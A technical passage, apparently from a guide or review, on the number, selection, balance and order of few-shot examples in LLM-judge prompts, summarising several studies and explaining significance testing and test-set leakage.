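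Errors in the human labels also make the curve harder to read. Suppose one in ten yes-or-no labels in the test set is wrong, and the judge's mistakes are independent of the labelling mistakes. A judge that is right 90% of the time then agrees with 82% of the labels, and one that is right 95% of the time agrees with 86%. The measured gain is four points instead of five, so a developer needs more test cases to detect it.

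Graders with different thresholds will give opposite verdicts on similar cases, and a larger set of examples is likely to contain more of these contradictions. A judge might therefore get worse beyond 20 examples because the graders disagree, even if the same number of consistent examples would have helped. If one person graded both the examples and the test cases, the judge may seem to improve when it has only learned that person's taste. Test labels from other graders would show whether the improvement is real.

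## How many examples help a judge

Few studies vary the number of examples in a judge's prompt, and those that do measure success in different ways. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that three examples made GPT-4 more consistent. In that test, they tried only zero and three examples and didn't compare GPT-4's verdicts with human ones.

### From zero to fifteen examples

Omar and colleagues did use human labels. On five of their datasets, they varied the number of random examples from 0 to 15 and tested each time whether the judge could replace a human annotator. In most cases, the statistic that determines the test result changed little after three to five examples. Only four pass-or-fail results changed after five, so they used five examples in their main experiments.

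Two datasets were exceptions. On EPIC, which is about irony, the results depended more on the number of examples. On SOMOS, which contains ratings of synthetic speech, two of the three Gemini models kept improving up to 15 examples. But people barely agree on these datasets, with a human alpha of 0.20 on EPIC and 0.05 on SOMOS. When Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of three human raters on SOMOS, the group's alpha was −0.14 without examples and 0.03 with five, which is already close to the human level. These exceptions are therefore only weak evidence that a judge needs 15 examples on a task where graders agree.

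Small differences from one number of examples to the next may also be noise. When Omar and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and increased the number of test items from 200 to 300, the same statistic changed by up to 0.05.

The full results compare zero and five examples on many more datasets. The table covers the 12 text datasets, each with 11 judges, and shows how many judges agreed more or less closely with humans when given examples. The remaining judges had the same score to two decimals with and without examples.

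| What the judges rated | Human alpha | Better with five examples | Worse | Average change in alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 11 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Hate speech | 0.53 | 8 | 1 | +0.06 |
| Abusive messages | 0.72 | 8 | 3 | +0.05 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 7 | 2 | +0.03 |
| Safety of conversations | 0.20 | 9 | 1 | +0.03 |
| Irony | 0.20 | 8 | 2 | +0.02 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 4 | 4 | +0.01 |
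| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.28 | 6 | 3 | 0.00 |
| Moral judgments | 0.38 | 5 | 6 | 0.00 |
| Preferences between two answers | 0.28 | 2 | 8 | −0.02 |
| Quality of prompts | 0.37 | 3 | 6 | −0.03 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 2 | 8 | −0.03 |

The alpha in the last column measures agreement among two humans and the judge. Only two of the three pairs include the judge, so the change in alpha understates the effect on the judge. If the judge uses each label about as often as the humans do, alpha changes by two thirds as much as the judge's agreement with a human. The gain of 0.15 on loneliness then corresponds to a gain of about 0.22 in the judge's agreement with a human.

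Companies usually ask an LLM judge to rate the quality of a text or pick the better of two, and the three datasets at the bottom are the closest to those tasks. The largest gains came on labels that depend on a convention, such as how lonely a text has to sound to count as severe. A judge can learn that kind of cutoff from a few graded examples. But the reasons one summary is better than another differ from case to case, so five random examples may help little in judging the next one.

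However, the losses at the bottom are small. If all the judges received the same five examples, one unlucky set could also have lowered most of their scores.

### Hundreds of examples written by the judge

*Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested up to 512 examples. GPT-4o scored a Llama 3 model's answers to 200 school mathematics problems on a scale from 1 to 10. The examples were answers to other problems, with scores and reasons that came from GPT-4o rather than a human. GPT-4o had scored those answers without seeing any examples.

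Song and colleagues compared two prompt templates. In "Many-Shot with Reference", every example is complete and could look like this:

> Question: A box holds 12 pencils. How many pencils are in 5 boxes? Answer: 12 × 5 = 60, so there are 60 pencils. Rating: 9. Reason: The answer is correct and shows the calculation, but explains little.

In "Many-Shot without Reference", most examples stop after the answer ("60 pencils"), and only the last four include an evaluation to show the judge how to write one. Comparing this template with one whose examples all include evaluations would show whether the judge needs to see the scores and reasons in every example, or mainly needs to see what kind of problems and answers to expect.

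In a preliminary test without examples, nearly half of GPT-4o's ratings differed between two runs. When the examples included scores and reasons, its ratings became more consistent as the number of examples grew, but the improvement had stopped by 256. Adding more questions and answers without them made almost no difference.

Song and colleagues think that many examples reduce the judge's biases. A simpler explanation is that the examples show the judge which scores it usually gives. If most of those scores are 9s, the judge will give more 9s, so two runs will agree more often without being more accurate.

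They also tested whether examples improved the evaluations, by having GPT-4o choose the better of two, one written with examples and one without. In one order, GPT-4o clearly preferred the evaluations written with examples. In the reverse order, it came to prefer them only as the number of examples grew, so with few examples the result depended heavily on the order. Swapping the labels A and B also changed the results. After averaging over both orders and both labelings, the evaluations written with examples still won, and their lead kept growing up to 512 examples.

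This is weak evidence of quality, because GPT-4o wrote the examples, wrote both evaluations and then chose between them. It may have preferred the style of its own examples. It also saw the written reasons, so a more polished explanation could win even if the score was no better. Because the problems have known solutions, Song and colleagues could have tested quality more directly by counting how often GPT-4o gave a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one.

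Another problem with the result for 512 examples is that the prompts may not have fit in GPT-4o's context window, which holds 128,000 tokens. The paper lists their average length as 198,500, in characters according to the table and in tokens according to the caption. Tokens seem more likely, because the listed length with one example is only 700, while the instructions alone have about 900 characters. The paper also names 128 as its largest number of examples in one place but discusses 256 and 512 in another. The gains up to 128 examples are therefore better supported than the later ones, but even they are gains in consistency and in GPT-4o's own assessments.

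### Relevance to a search query

Search engines are tested on whether the documents they return are relevant to a query. In Otero and Parapar (2026), *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, humans labelled the top three results from each search system, and Llama-3.1-8B labelled the rest down to rank ten. The model's examples were documents that humans had already judged for the same query.

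Otero and Parapar tried one, two and three random examples, and then all the judged documents at once. They did this with a mix of relevant and irrelevant documents, and again with only relevant ones. The table shows the F1 against human labels for DL-19, which has short passages, and TREC-8, which has long documents.

| Examples | DL-19, mixed | DL-19, relevant only | TREC-8, mixed | TREC-8, relevant only |
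|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| One | 0.835 | 0.865 | 0.697 | 0.768 |
| Two | 0.854 | 0.869 | 0.710 | 0.741 |
| Three | 0.856 | 0.875 | 0.727 | 0.732 |
| All judged documents | 0.889 | 0.874 | 0.747 | 0.654 |

The first example helped most. On these collections and a third one, DL-20, one mixed example gave 75% to 86% of the gain from three. The last row comes from a separate comparison whose zero-shot scores were also slightly higher (0.777 and 0.520), so the added examples don't account for all of the rise between using three examples and using all of them.

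On TREC-8, the judge got steadily worse as it saw more relevant documents. Otero and Parapar attribute this to the length of the documents, which fill up the context window and strain the model's attention, but the lack of examples labelled irrelevant is a more likely cause. The judge did much better with all the judged documents, a longer set that adds the irrelevant documents to the relevant ones. Using all the irrelevant documents and no relevant ones gave an even higher F1 of 0.785. The video judge also became too lenient when most of its examples were accepted answers.

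A higher F1 doesn't guarantee that the judge is useful for comparing search systems, which is the purpose of the labels. Otero and Parapar therefore also checked whether the combined labels led to the same conclusions as the full set of human labels about which pairs of systems differed significantly. They measured this agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when all the conclusions match and around 0 when they match no better than chance.

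| Labels used to compare the systems | DL-19 | DL-20 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels for the top three results only | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Human labels and a zero-shot judge | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Human labels and a judge with one mixed example | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Human labels and a judge with three mixed examples | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

On the short passages, adding the judge's labels to the few human labels led to better conclusions than using the human labels alone, provided the judge was given at least a single example. With no examples, it led to worse ones. On the long documents, adding the judge's labels made the conclusions worse with any number of examples, even though three examples raised the judge's F1 from 0.515 to 0.727.

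### Six examples, but which six?

Otero and Parapar also ran the one-example prompt ten times with a different random example each time, and the F1 for many queries varied a lot. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) had models mark the relevant passages in Wikipedia articles, then compared the marked text with passages that humans had highlighted. They found large differences between three sets of six examples: one of very short articles, one of medium-length articles and one of longer articles.

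The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results on 4,858 articles, all of which contained something relevant. Precision and recall here are measured by the amount of text marked.

| Length of the six example articles | Precision | Recall | F1 | Articles in which the model found nothing relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 0.619 | 0.716 | 0.664 | 19 |
| Medium | 0.611 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 340 |
| Longer | 0.578 | 0.809 | 0.675 | 173 |

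F1 changed by less than 4 points, but recall changed by 14. With one set, the model's false reports that there was nothing to mark were 18 times as common as with another. F1 alone would hide most of these differences, because recall and precision moved in opposite directions.

The smaller Llama-3.1-8B sometimes copied the structure of the whole prompt, which contained six examples and presented the case to be judged as the seventh. With the set of longer articles, Llama invented an eighth in 13.6% of cases on one collection and 16% on the other. A program that reads only the last verdict in the output would then record a verdict on an invented case. GPT-4.1-mini never invented an extra case.

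Saha and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald compared seven ways of choosing examples for a Llama judge. McKechnie and colleagues recommended using many examples and taking them from the same query as the document to be judged. The results with mixed examples on DL-19 and TREC-8 fit this advice, since those examples all came from the same query and F1 kept rising as more were added. The relevant-only examples also came from the same query, but adding more of them made the judge worse on TREC-8, so the advice should also require examples with both labels.

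### Past ratings of the same test set

Examples can be even closer to the case being judged. *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (2024) presents Specialist AutoMQM, a judge that marks errors in machine translations. Its examples are people's ratings of earlier translations from the same test set. A company that tests every new version of its chatbot on the same questions could likewise show the judge how staff graded earlier answers to each question. Such a judge is specialized for that test set, so its results there would be little evidence of how well it judges answers to new questions.

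The paper also tests whether such a judge picks up one rater's taste, using Chinese-to-English translations that eight people had each rated. One rater supplies the examples and one supplies the correct labels, and the test covers all 64 combinations, including those where the same person supplies both. A clearly higher score in those cases would suggest that the judge had picked up that person's taste. A company with two graders could run the same check with four combinations.

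### Two examples in 27 languages

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts with seven other strategies, such as giving the judge a professional role or translating the prompt. Four open-weight models produced more than a million scores from 1 to 5 on translation, summarisation, question answering and mathematics. The few-shot prompt contained only two examples, a perfect output scored 5 and a completely wrong one scored 1.

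The choice of model accounted for 8.7% of the variation in the scores, and the prompting strategy for 1.2%. The interaction between them accounted for another 5.6%, because the same strategy had different effects on different models. Such an interaction can hide an effect when scores are averaged across models. Translating the prompt into the language of the text raised Gemma's average score by 0.83 points and lowered those of the other three models by 0.32, 0.20 and 0.10. The average change across all four was only 0.05 points, smaller than the change in any one model.

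The 1.2% measures how much the scores moved across all nine strategies together, not whether they became more accurate, so it doesn't show that examples hardly matter. Most of the outputs were also human-written reference texts that deserved high scores, which left little room for a good prompt to stand out. Gemma was an exception and gave reference answers to questions an average of only 2.29 with the zero-shot prompt. Its scores rose to the level of the other models under every other strategy, so fixing this problem didn't specifically require examples.

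Of the seven strategies tested on the three datasets with human scores, telling the judge it was a professional, such as an experienced translator, gave the highest average correlation with those scores, at 0.483. The few-shot prompt, which included two graded examples, gave a lower average correlation.

The examples didn't make scores more even across languages either. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.133 with examples and 0.135 without. It fell for Gemma and the smaller Qwen model and rose for Aya and the larger Qwen.

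Two extreme examples are a weak test of few-shot judging, though. Most models give a perfect translation a 5 and a completely wrong one a 1 without examples. Examples are more likely to help them distinguish a 3 from a 4, but neither of these shows that difference.

### Why the results differ

The table brings these measurements together, along with Lail and Markham's test of a single scored example.

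| Study | Judge and task | Examples | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4, choosing between answers | 0 and 3 | Same verdict in both orders | Rose from 65.0% to 77.5% |
| Song and colleagues | GPT-4o, scoring mathematics answers | 0 to 512 | Same score twice | Rose, then levelled off by 256 |
| Song and colleagues | GPT-4o, scoring mathematics answers | 0 to 512 | GPT-4o's own preference | Kept rising |
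| Omar and colleagues | Various models, five datasets | 0 to 15 | Replacing a human annotator | Little change beyond 3 to 5 |
| Omar and colleagues | 11 models, 12 text datasets | 0 and 5 | Alpha with humans | Better in 73 of 132 comparisons, worse in 44 |
| Otero and Parapar | Llama-3.1-8B, relevance | 0 to 3, and all | F1 with human labels | Most of the gain from the first example |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | Four open models, translation and summaries | 0 and 2 | Correlation with human scores | Below a prompt with a professional role |
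| Lail and Markham | GPT-5.4, finding the best of four answers | 0 and 1 | Correct choices | One or two points better with one call, almost no gain with eight |

The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. The only study in which hundreds of examples kept helping used no human labels. In studies that compared the judge's verdicts with human ones, most of the benefit came from the first few examples, and further gains were small or depended on the task. No study in the table tested a judge with 50, 100 and 200 examples against human labels, so it's unclear from this evidence whether a large, carefully graded set would beat a small one.

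The instructions explain another part. Llama's zero-shot prompt for relevance contained the query but no description of what the searcher wanted, so even a single example told it a great deal. Otero and Parapar also tried written descriptions, including some that a model had generated from the relevant documents. These are the results for TREC-8:

| What the prompt contained besides the query | F1 |
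|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.520 |
| All judged documents as examples | 0.747 |
| A description written by a person | 0.766 |
| A description generated from relevant documents | 0.827 |
| The generated description and three mixed examples | 0.771 |

One paragraph written by a person helped the judge slightly more than all the examples did, and adding examples to the generated description made the judge worse. Examples also lowered F1 on DL-19, from 0.877 to between 0.82 and 0.84, but raised it on DL-20, from 0.824 to as much as 0.849. Examples therefore seem to help most when they supply something the instructions leave out. A judge whose prompt already defines each fault well should gain less from its first example than Llama did.

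The effect of examples also depends on the model. In their text experiments, Omar and colleagues used six open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and five proprietary Gemini and GPT models from 2026 as judges. Excluding the loneliness dataset, on which every judge improved, five examples improved the open models in 39 of 66 comparisons and made them worse in 19. The proprietary models improved in 23 of 55 comparisons and got worse in 25. The average change in alpha, ignoring direction, was 0.06 for the open models and 0.03 for the proprietary ones.

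Five random examples were about as likely to hurt the stronger models as to help them. All five of these models got slightly worse at rating summaries, and none got better at predicting which of two answers people would prefer. On loneliness, though, the same models gained between 0.09 and 0.27, so a strong model can still learn a lot from examples when people apply a scale consistently and the model doesn't yet know how to.

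## Choosing the examples and setting their number

Most of the studies of judges used random examples or a single fixed set. A developer can choose more deliberately, by picking typical cases, using cases the judge got wrong, covering the range of scores, or retrieving cases similar to the one being judged. There is some evidence on each method, but few experiments compare them on the same judge.

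### Typical cases, picked by hand

Zhang and colleagues started with typical cases from their "train" data and revised them according to the results on "eval". In one such round, the refusal judge might flag six "eval" answers that staff had accepted, four of which refer the customer to a workshop. The developer would then add a "train" case in which staff accepted such a referral. The judge might also have begun to flag every answer without a number because the reasons in one example list a missing figure as a fault, so the developer would rewrite those reasons. They would also delete an example that staff graded under an old rule, then run the judge on "eval" again to see whether the changes helped.

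The new example should come from "train", not from the "eval" case that exposed the problem. If that case were in the prompt, the judge could copy the verdict from the prompt the next time it ran on "eval".

The repeated tuning doesn't seem to have overfitted TALEC's few-shot judge to "eval", since the judge's correlation with human scores differed by at most 0.023 between "eval" and "test" on all four tasks. Combined judging was less stable on knowledge questions, where its correlation was 0.86 on "eval" but only 0.71 on "test". A developer who had looked only at "eval" would have overestimated it.

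Zhang and colleagues never compared their hand-picked examples with random ones, so it's unclear how much hand-picking contributed. The examples may also suit one model better than another. With Qwen-72B-Chat as the judge, in-context learning reached a "test" correlation of only 0.14 on titles, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4. Qwen was the weaker model anyway, and the researchers don't mention retuning the examples for it.

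### Cases the judge got wrong

*ALLURE* (Hasanbeig, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) built its examples from the judge's mistakes. GPT-4 judged whether eight language models had solved planning puzzles, such as finding a route through a set of rooms. A program compared the models' answers with the known solutions and picked out the cases that GPT-4 had apparently marked wrongly. After a person checked the corrected label, each case became an example for similar puzzles.

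One such example showed that "3, Left, 6" is a correct answer when the solution is "3, 6", because "left" only names the path between the rooms. GPT-4 then accepted "1, Left, 2" in a different puzzle, an answer it had rejected before.

The kind of mistake the examples illustrated mattered a lot. GPT-4 made 19 errors with all the examples. Removing the examples of answers that had fooled it by repeating keywords from the puzzle raised this to 62, while removing the examples of long, rambling arguments raised it only to 23. The two groups may have differed in size, so part of this contrast could come from the number of examples removed.

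GPT-4's performance fell as the number of examples grew to 30, then recovered by 45. A developer who stopped at 30 would have concluded that more examples only hurt. But Hasanbeig and colleagues don't describe a separate test set, so some of the improvement may come from testing on cases that were also in the prompt.

LangChain's evaluation tool, LangSmith, offers a similar process. When a person corrects a judge's score, the software stores the case with the new score and the person's explanation, and adds it to later prompts. By default it uses five examples, chosen at random if more are stored. LangChain suggests using fewer if the examples are long and more if they are short, but gives no measurements to support the default.

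A collection of the judge's mistakes reflects the judge's bias. On the "eval" data for knowledge questions, TALEC's few-shot judge wrongly marked 23 sound answers as incorrect and missed one answer that was incorrect. Five examples drawn at random from these 24 mistakes would include no incorrect answer 79% of the time, and the judge might then stop flagging errors altogether. Drawing examples separately from each label avoids this, and so does adding some cases that the judge got right.

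### Covering the range of scores

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a judge that rates short stories from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including empathy and engagement. The researchers kept 20% of their 97 human-rated stories, about 19, as a pool of possible examples and used the rest to validate the judge.

They chose the examples by k-means clustering, which treats a story's five scores as the coordinates of a point and sorts the points into groups around common centres. Taking stories from different groups gives the judge strong, weak and mixed stories, where a random draw might give it five of similar quality. The table shows the Spearman correlation with the average human ratings:

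| Judge | Examples | Empathy | Engagement | Average of all five qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 0.596 | 0.450 | 0.573 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 0.637 | 0.507 | 0.606 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 | 0.671 | 0.387 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, step-by-step reasoning | 10 | 0.658 | 0.356 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 0.702 | 0.407 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7 | 0.602 | 0.564 | 0.567 |
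| The best of these for each quality | 5 to 10 | 0.702 | 0.564 | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o, from an earlier study | 0 | – | – | about 0.51 |

Seven examples look best for Llama 3.1, but a lead of 0.03 is weak evidence. A single correlation of 0.6 on 78 stories has a standard error of about 0.08, and averaging over five qualities doesn't reduce the error enough to change that. The only zero-shot result comes from a different model in an earlier study, so we can't tell whether the examples helped at all. The researchers also didn't try random examples, and there is little room for selection when the judge uses 10 of 19 stories.

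They then used the combination that had reached a correlation of 0.644 to judge 60 pairs of new stories, each with one story by a reasoning model and one by a model without such training. The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 pairs, while human readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. The readers barely agreed with one another (alpha 0.07), so no judge could have matched them closely, but the validation had not revealed such a one-sided preference. The 97 stories used for validation came from people and from models from 2023, many of them weak, and varied much more in quality than the new ones. Examples and validation cases should therefore come from the kind of output that the judge will grade.

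### Similar cases

Retrieval works well for sorting bank customers' questions, but results are mixed for labels that depend more on opinion. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) tested small open models on texts that human annotators had labelled differently, such as possible hate speech about Brexit. Retrieving examples with similar wording worked better than choosing examples that the annotators had disagreed on.

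*CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) reports the opposite for classifying sentences as subjective or objective. GPT-4o-mini reached an average F1 of 0.76 with random examples and 0.70 with the most similar ones. Its precision on subjective sentences fell from 0.69 to 0.52, while recall hardly changed. This may be because similar sentences often share a label, so the examples in the prompt mostly have one label. A judge's developer could guard against this by retrieving both the most similar faulty answer and the most similar sound one.

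When an LLM judges search results, examples from the same query seem to help most, but Saha and colleagues consider it impractical to supply them for every query in a large collection. A company whose customers keep asking new questions has the same problem. Using retrieved examples also gives up most of the savings from prompt caching.

### Balance and order

An equal number of examples for each label is a sensible default, but not always the best choice. Otero and Parapar compared search systems using labels from a judge that saw either one relevant document or one document of either kind, relevant or irrelevant. The conclusions matched those from human labels better with the relevant document, with a Matthews coefficient of 0.91 against 0.88 on DL-19, 0.87 against 0.82 on DL-20 and 0.73 against 0.62 on TREC-8. A relevant document is more informative because it shows what the searcher wants,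 not just something to rule out. When the judge saw all the available documents, the mixed set did at least as well as the relevant documents alone on every collection.

*The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2024) tested how the balance and order of examples affect an LLM judge. Three versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 graded 72 English essays with 117 different few-shot prompts. Each prompt contained one to three example essays that experts had rated high, medium or low. The prompts covered every possible sequence of ratings, with three different sets of essays for each sequence.

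The rating of the last example affected the scores more than the mix of ratings did. For prompts with the same three ratings, the published coefficients imply that ending on a high-rated essay instead of a low-rated one raised GPT-3.5's scores by 0.27 to 0.38 points on a five-point scale. For GPT-4 the difference was at most 0.06 points, and the mix of ratings had no significant effect. In the newest version of GPT-3.5, more low-rated examples raised the scores, as if the new essay looked better by comparison. The newest GPT-4 agreed best with the experts when it had no examples.

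On tasks other than judging, *Order Matters* (2025) found that reordering a set of examples changed results about as much as replacing the set. Testing 64 to 128 orders on a small amount of labelled data was enough to find one close to the best. The experiments used models with up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5-nano, so order may matter less for a strong judge. A developer can check this by running the chosen set in three or four orders. If hardly any verdicts change, any fixed order will do.

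### Borderline cases and written reasons

An example of an obvious refusal gives a judge little new information, which is an argument for borderline examples. However, *Bridging the Gap* found that examples on which annotators had disagreed gave inconsistent results, and it suggests that they were too ambiguous. That problem doesn't rule out borderline cases on which staff have reached a firm decision, such as the referral to a workshop. There seems to be no published test of such cases in a judge's prompt.

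The evidence on written reasons is also weak. Song and colleagues tested a prompt without reasons, but it also left out most of the scores, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. A developer can measure that effect by running the same examples and verdicts with and without the reasons.

LangChain recommends including explanations, and so does *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide based on work with more than 30 companies. In the guide's method, one expert in the field marks each output pass or fail and writes a critique that a new employee could understand. The guide suggests starting with about 30 cases and continuing until no new kinds of failure appear. The expert reviews all of these cases, but only some of them go into the prompt.

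In the guide's sample critiques, the passes open with praise ("The AI successfully executed the user's request") and the fails open with the fault, so the first words give away the verdict. TALEC's uniform format was meant to prevent this. The developer should keep the expert's reasoning but rewrite the openings.

### Finding the number

Developers and researchers often set the number of examples without testing it. Saha and colleagues, for instance, used six because of the limit on their prompt's length. With a few hundred labelled cases, a developer can measure how many are worth including:

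1. Divide the cases into a pool for examples, a development set and a final test set. Put all answers to the same question in the same part.
2. Run the judge without examples on the development set.
3. Shuffle the pool and use the first 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 cases as examples. Repeat this with at least five shuffles.
4. Average the results for each number of examples and compare the numbers case by case.
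5. Choose the smallest number whose result is within the margin of error of the best.
6. Run the final prompt once on the test set.

The third step follows *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025), which adds examples one at a time in a random order and averages over many runs, so that the result depends less on which examples were chosen and their order. If the fault is rare, the developer should shuffle faulty and sound cases separately and alternate between them, because otherwise the smaller sets may contain no faulty cases.

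With 200 development cases and five shuffles, the whole procedure takes 5,200 calls. If each example is 600 tokens and each case is 1,200, the calls cost about $75 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 without caching, which is usually less than the human labels will cost.

Suppose the judge is right 74% of the time with no examples, 79% with one, 83% with three, 85% with five, 86% with ten and 85% with 20. If the standard error of the differences is 1.5 points, five is the smallest number of examples within one standard error of the best result, so the developer would use five. To calculate that error, they can take the share of shuffles in which the judge got each case right with five examples, subtract the share with ten, and measure how much these differences vary between cases. Resampling the shuffles along with the cases also accounts for chance differences between shuffles.

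This rule can mislead when the development set is small, because the error is then so large that even the zero-shot prompt may fall within it. The developer should decide in advance how big a loss would matter, and label enough cases to detect it.

The shuffles also give a fair test of hand-picking examples. If a carefully chosen set of five does no better than the average random set of five, hand-picking them wasn't worth the effort.

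It also helps to keep each rater's labels instead of only the majority or average. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of judges for code summaries and commit messages, warns that when raters disagree, combined labels often make a judge appear to match or surpass humans.

### Is 84 better than 80?

Suppose prompt A matches the human label on 80 of 100 cases and prompt B on 84. Both prompts judged the same cases, so the developer can count where they differ:

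| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 76 | 4 |
| **A wrong** | 8 | 12 |

The 76 cases that both got right and the 12 that both got wrong don't help to decide which prompt is better. The comparison rests on the other 12, which B won by 8 to 4. McNemar's test asks how often a split at least this uneven would happen if each of these cases were equally likely to go either way, like 12 tosses of a coin. There are 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences of tosses, and 1 + 12 + 66 + 220 + 495 = 794 of them contain at most four heads. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction, the probability is

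p = 2 × 794 / 4,096 ≈ 0.39

A gap this large would appear about two times in five even if the prompts were equally good. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 11, so the developer hasn't established that B is better. If B had won by 10 to 2, p would be 0.04. With the same four-point gain on 400 cases, split 32 to 16, p would be 0.03.

### Why the best score is too high

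Trying many prompts makes this problem worse. Five numbers of examples and five shuffles give 25 prompts. Suppose each prompt would be right 80% of the time in the long run. On 100 cases, some will score higher than others by luck. If any two of them differ on about 12 cases, as A and B did, the best of the 25 will score about 85 on average. A developer who reported that score would overstate the prompt's accuracy by about five points.

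For this reason, the procedure compares averages over the shuffles and leaves the final test set untouched until the end. The winning prompt was chosen for its score on the development set, so that score may overstate how well it does on new cases. For the story judge, the researchers picked the best of six judges for each quality and measured the correlation of 0.644 on the same stories. They describe the figure as probably optimistic.

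Overlap between the examples and the test cases also inflates the score. If 20 of the 100 test cases are in the prompt with their verdicts, the judge can copy those verdicts. A judge that gets 80% of the other cases right then scores 64 + 20 = 84. With five shared cases it would score only 81, so adding examples from the test set raises the score even if the judge is no better on the other cases.

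A company that corrects its judge's scores in LangSmith and then reruns the judge on the same dataset may unknowingly test it on cases that are now in its prompt. To avoid this, the company would have to remove the corrected cases from the test, along with other answers to the same questions.
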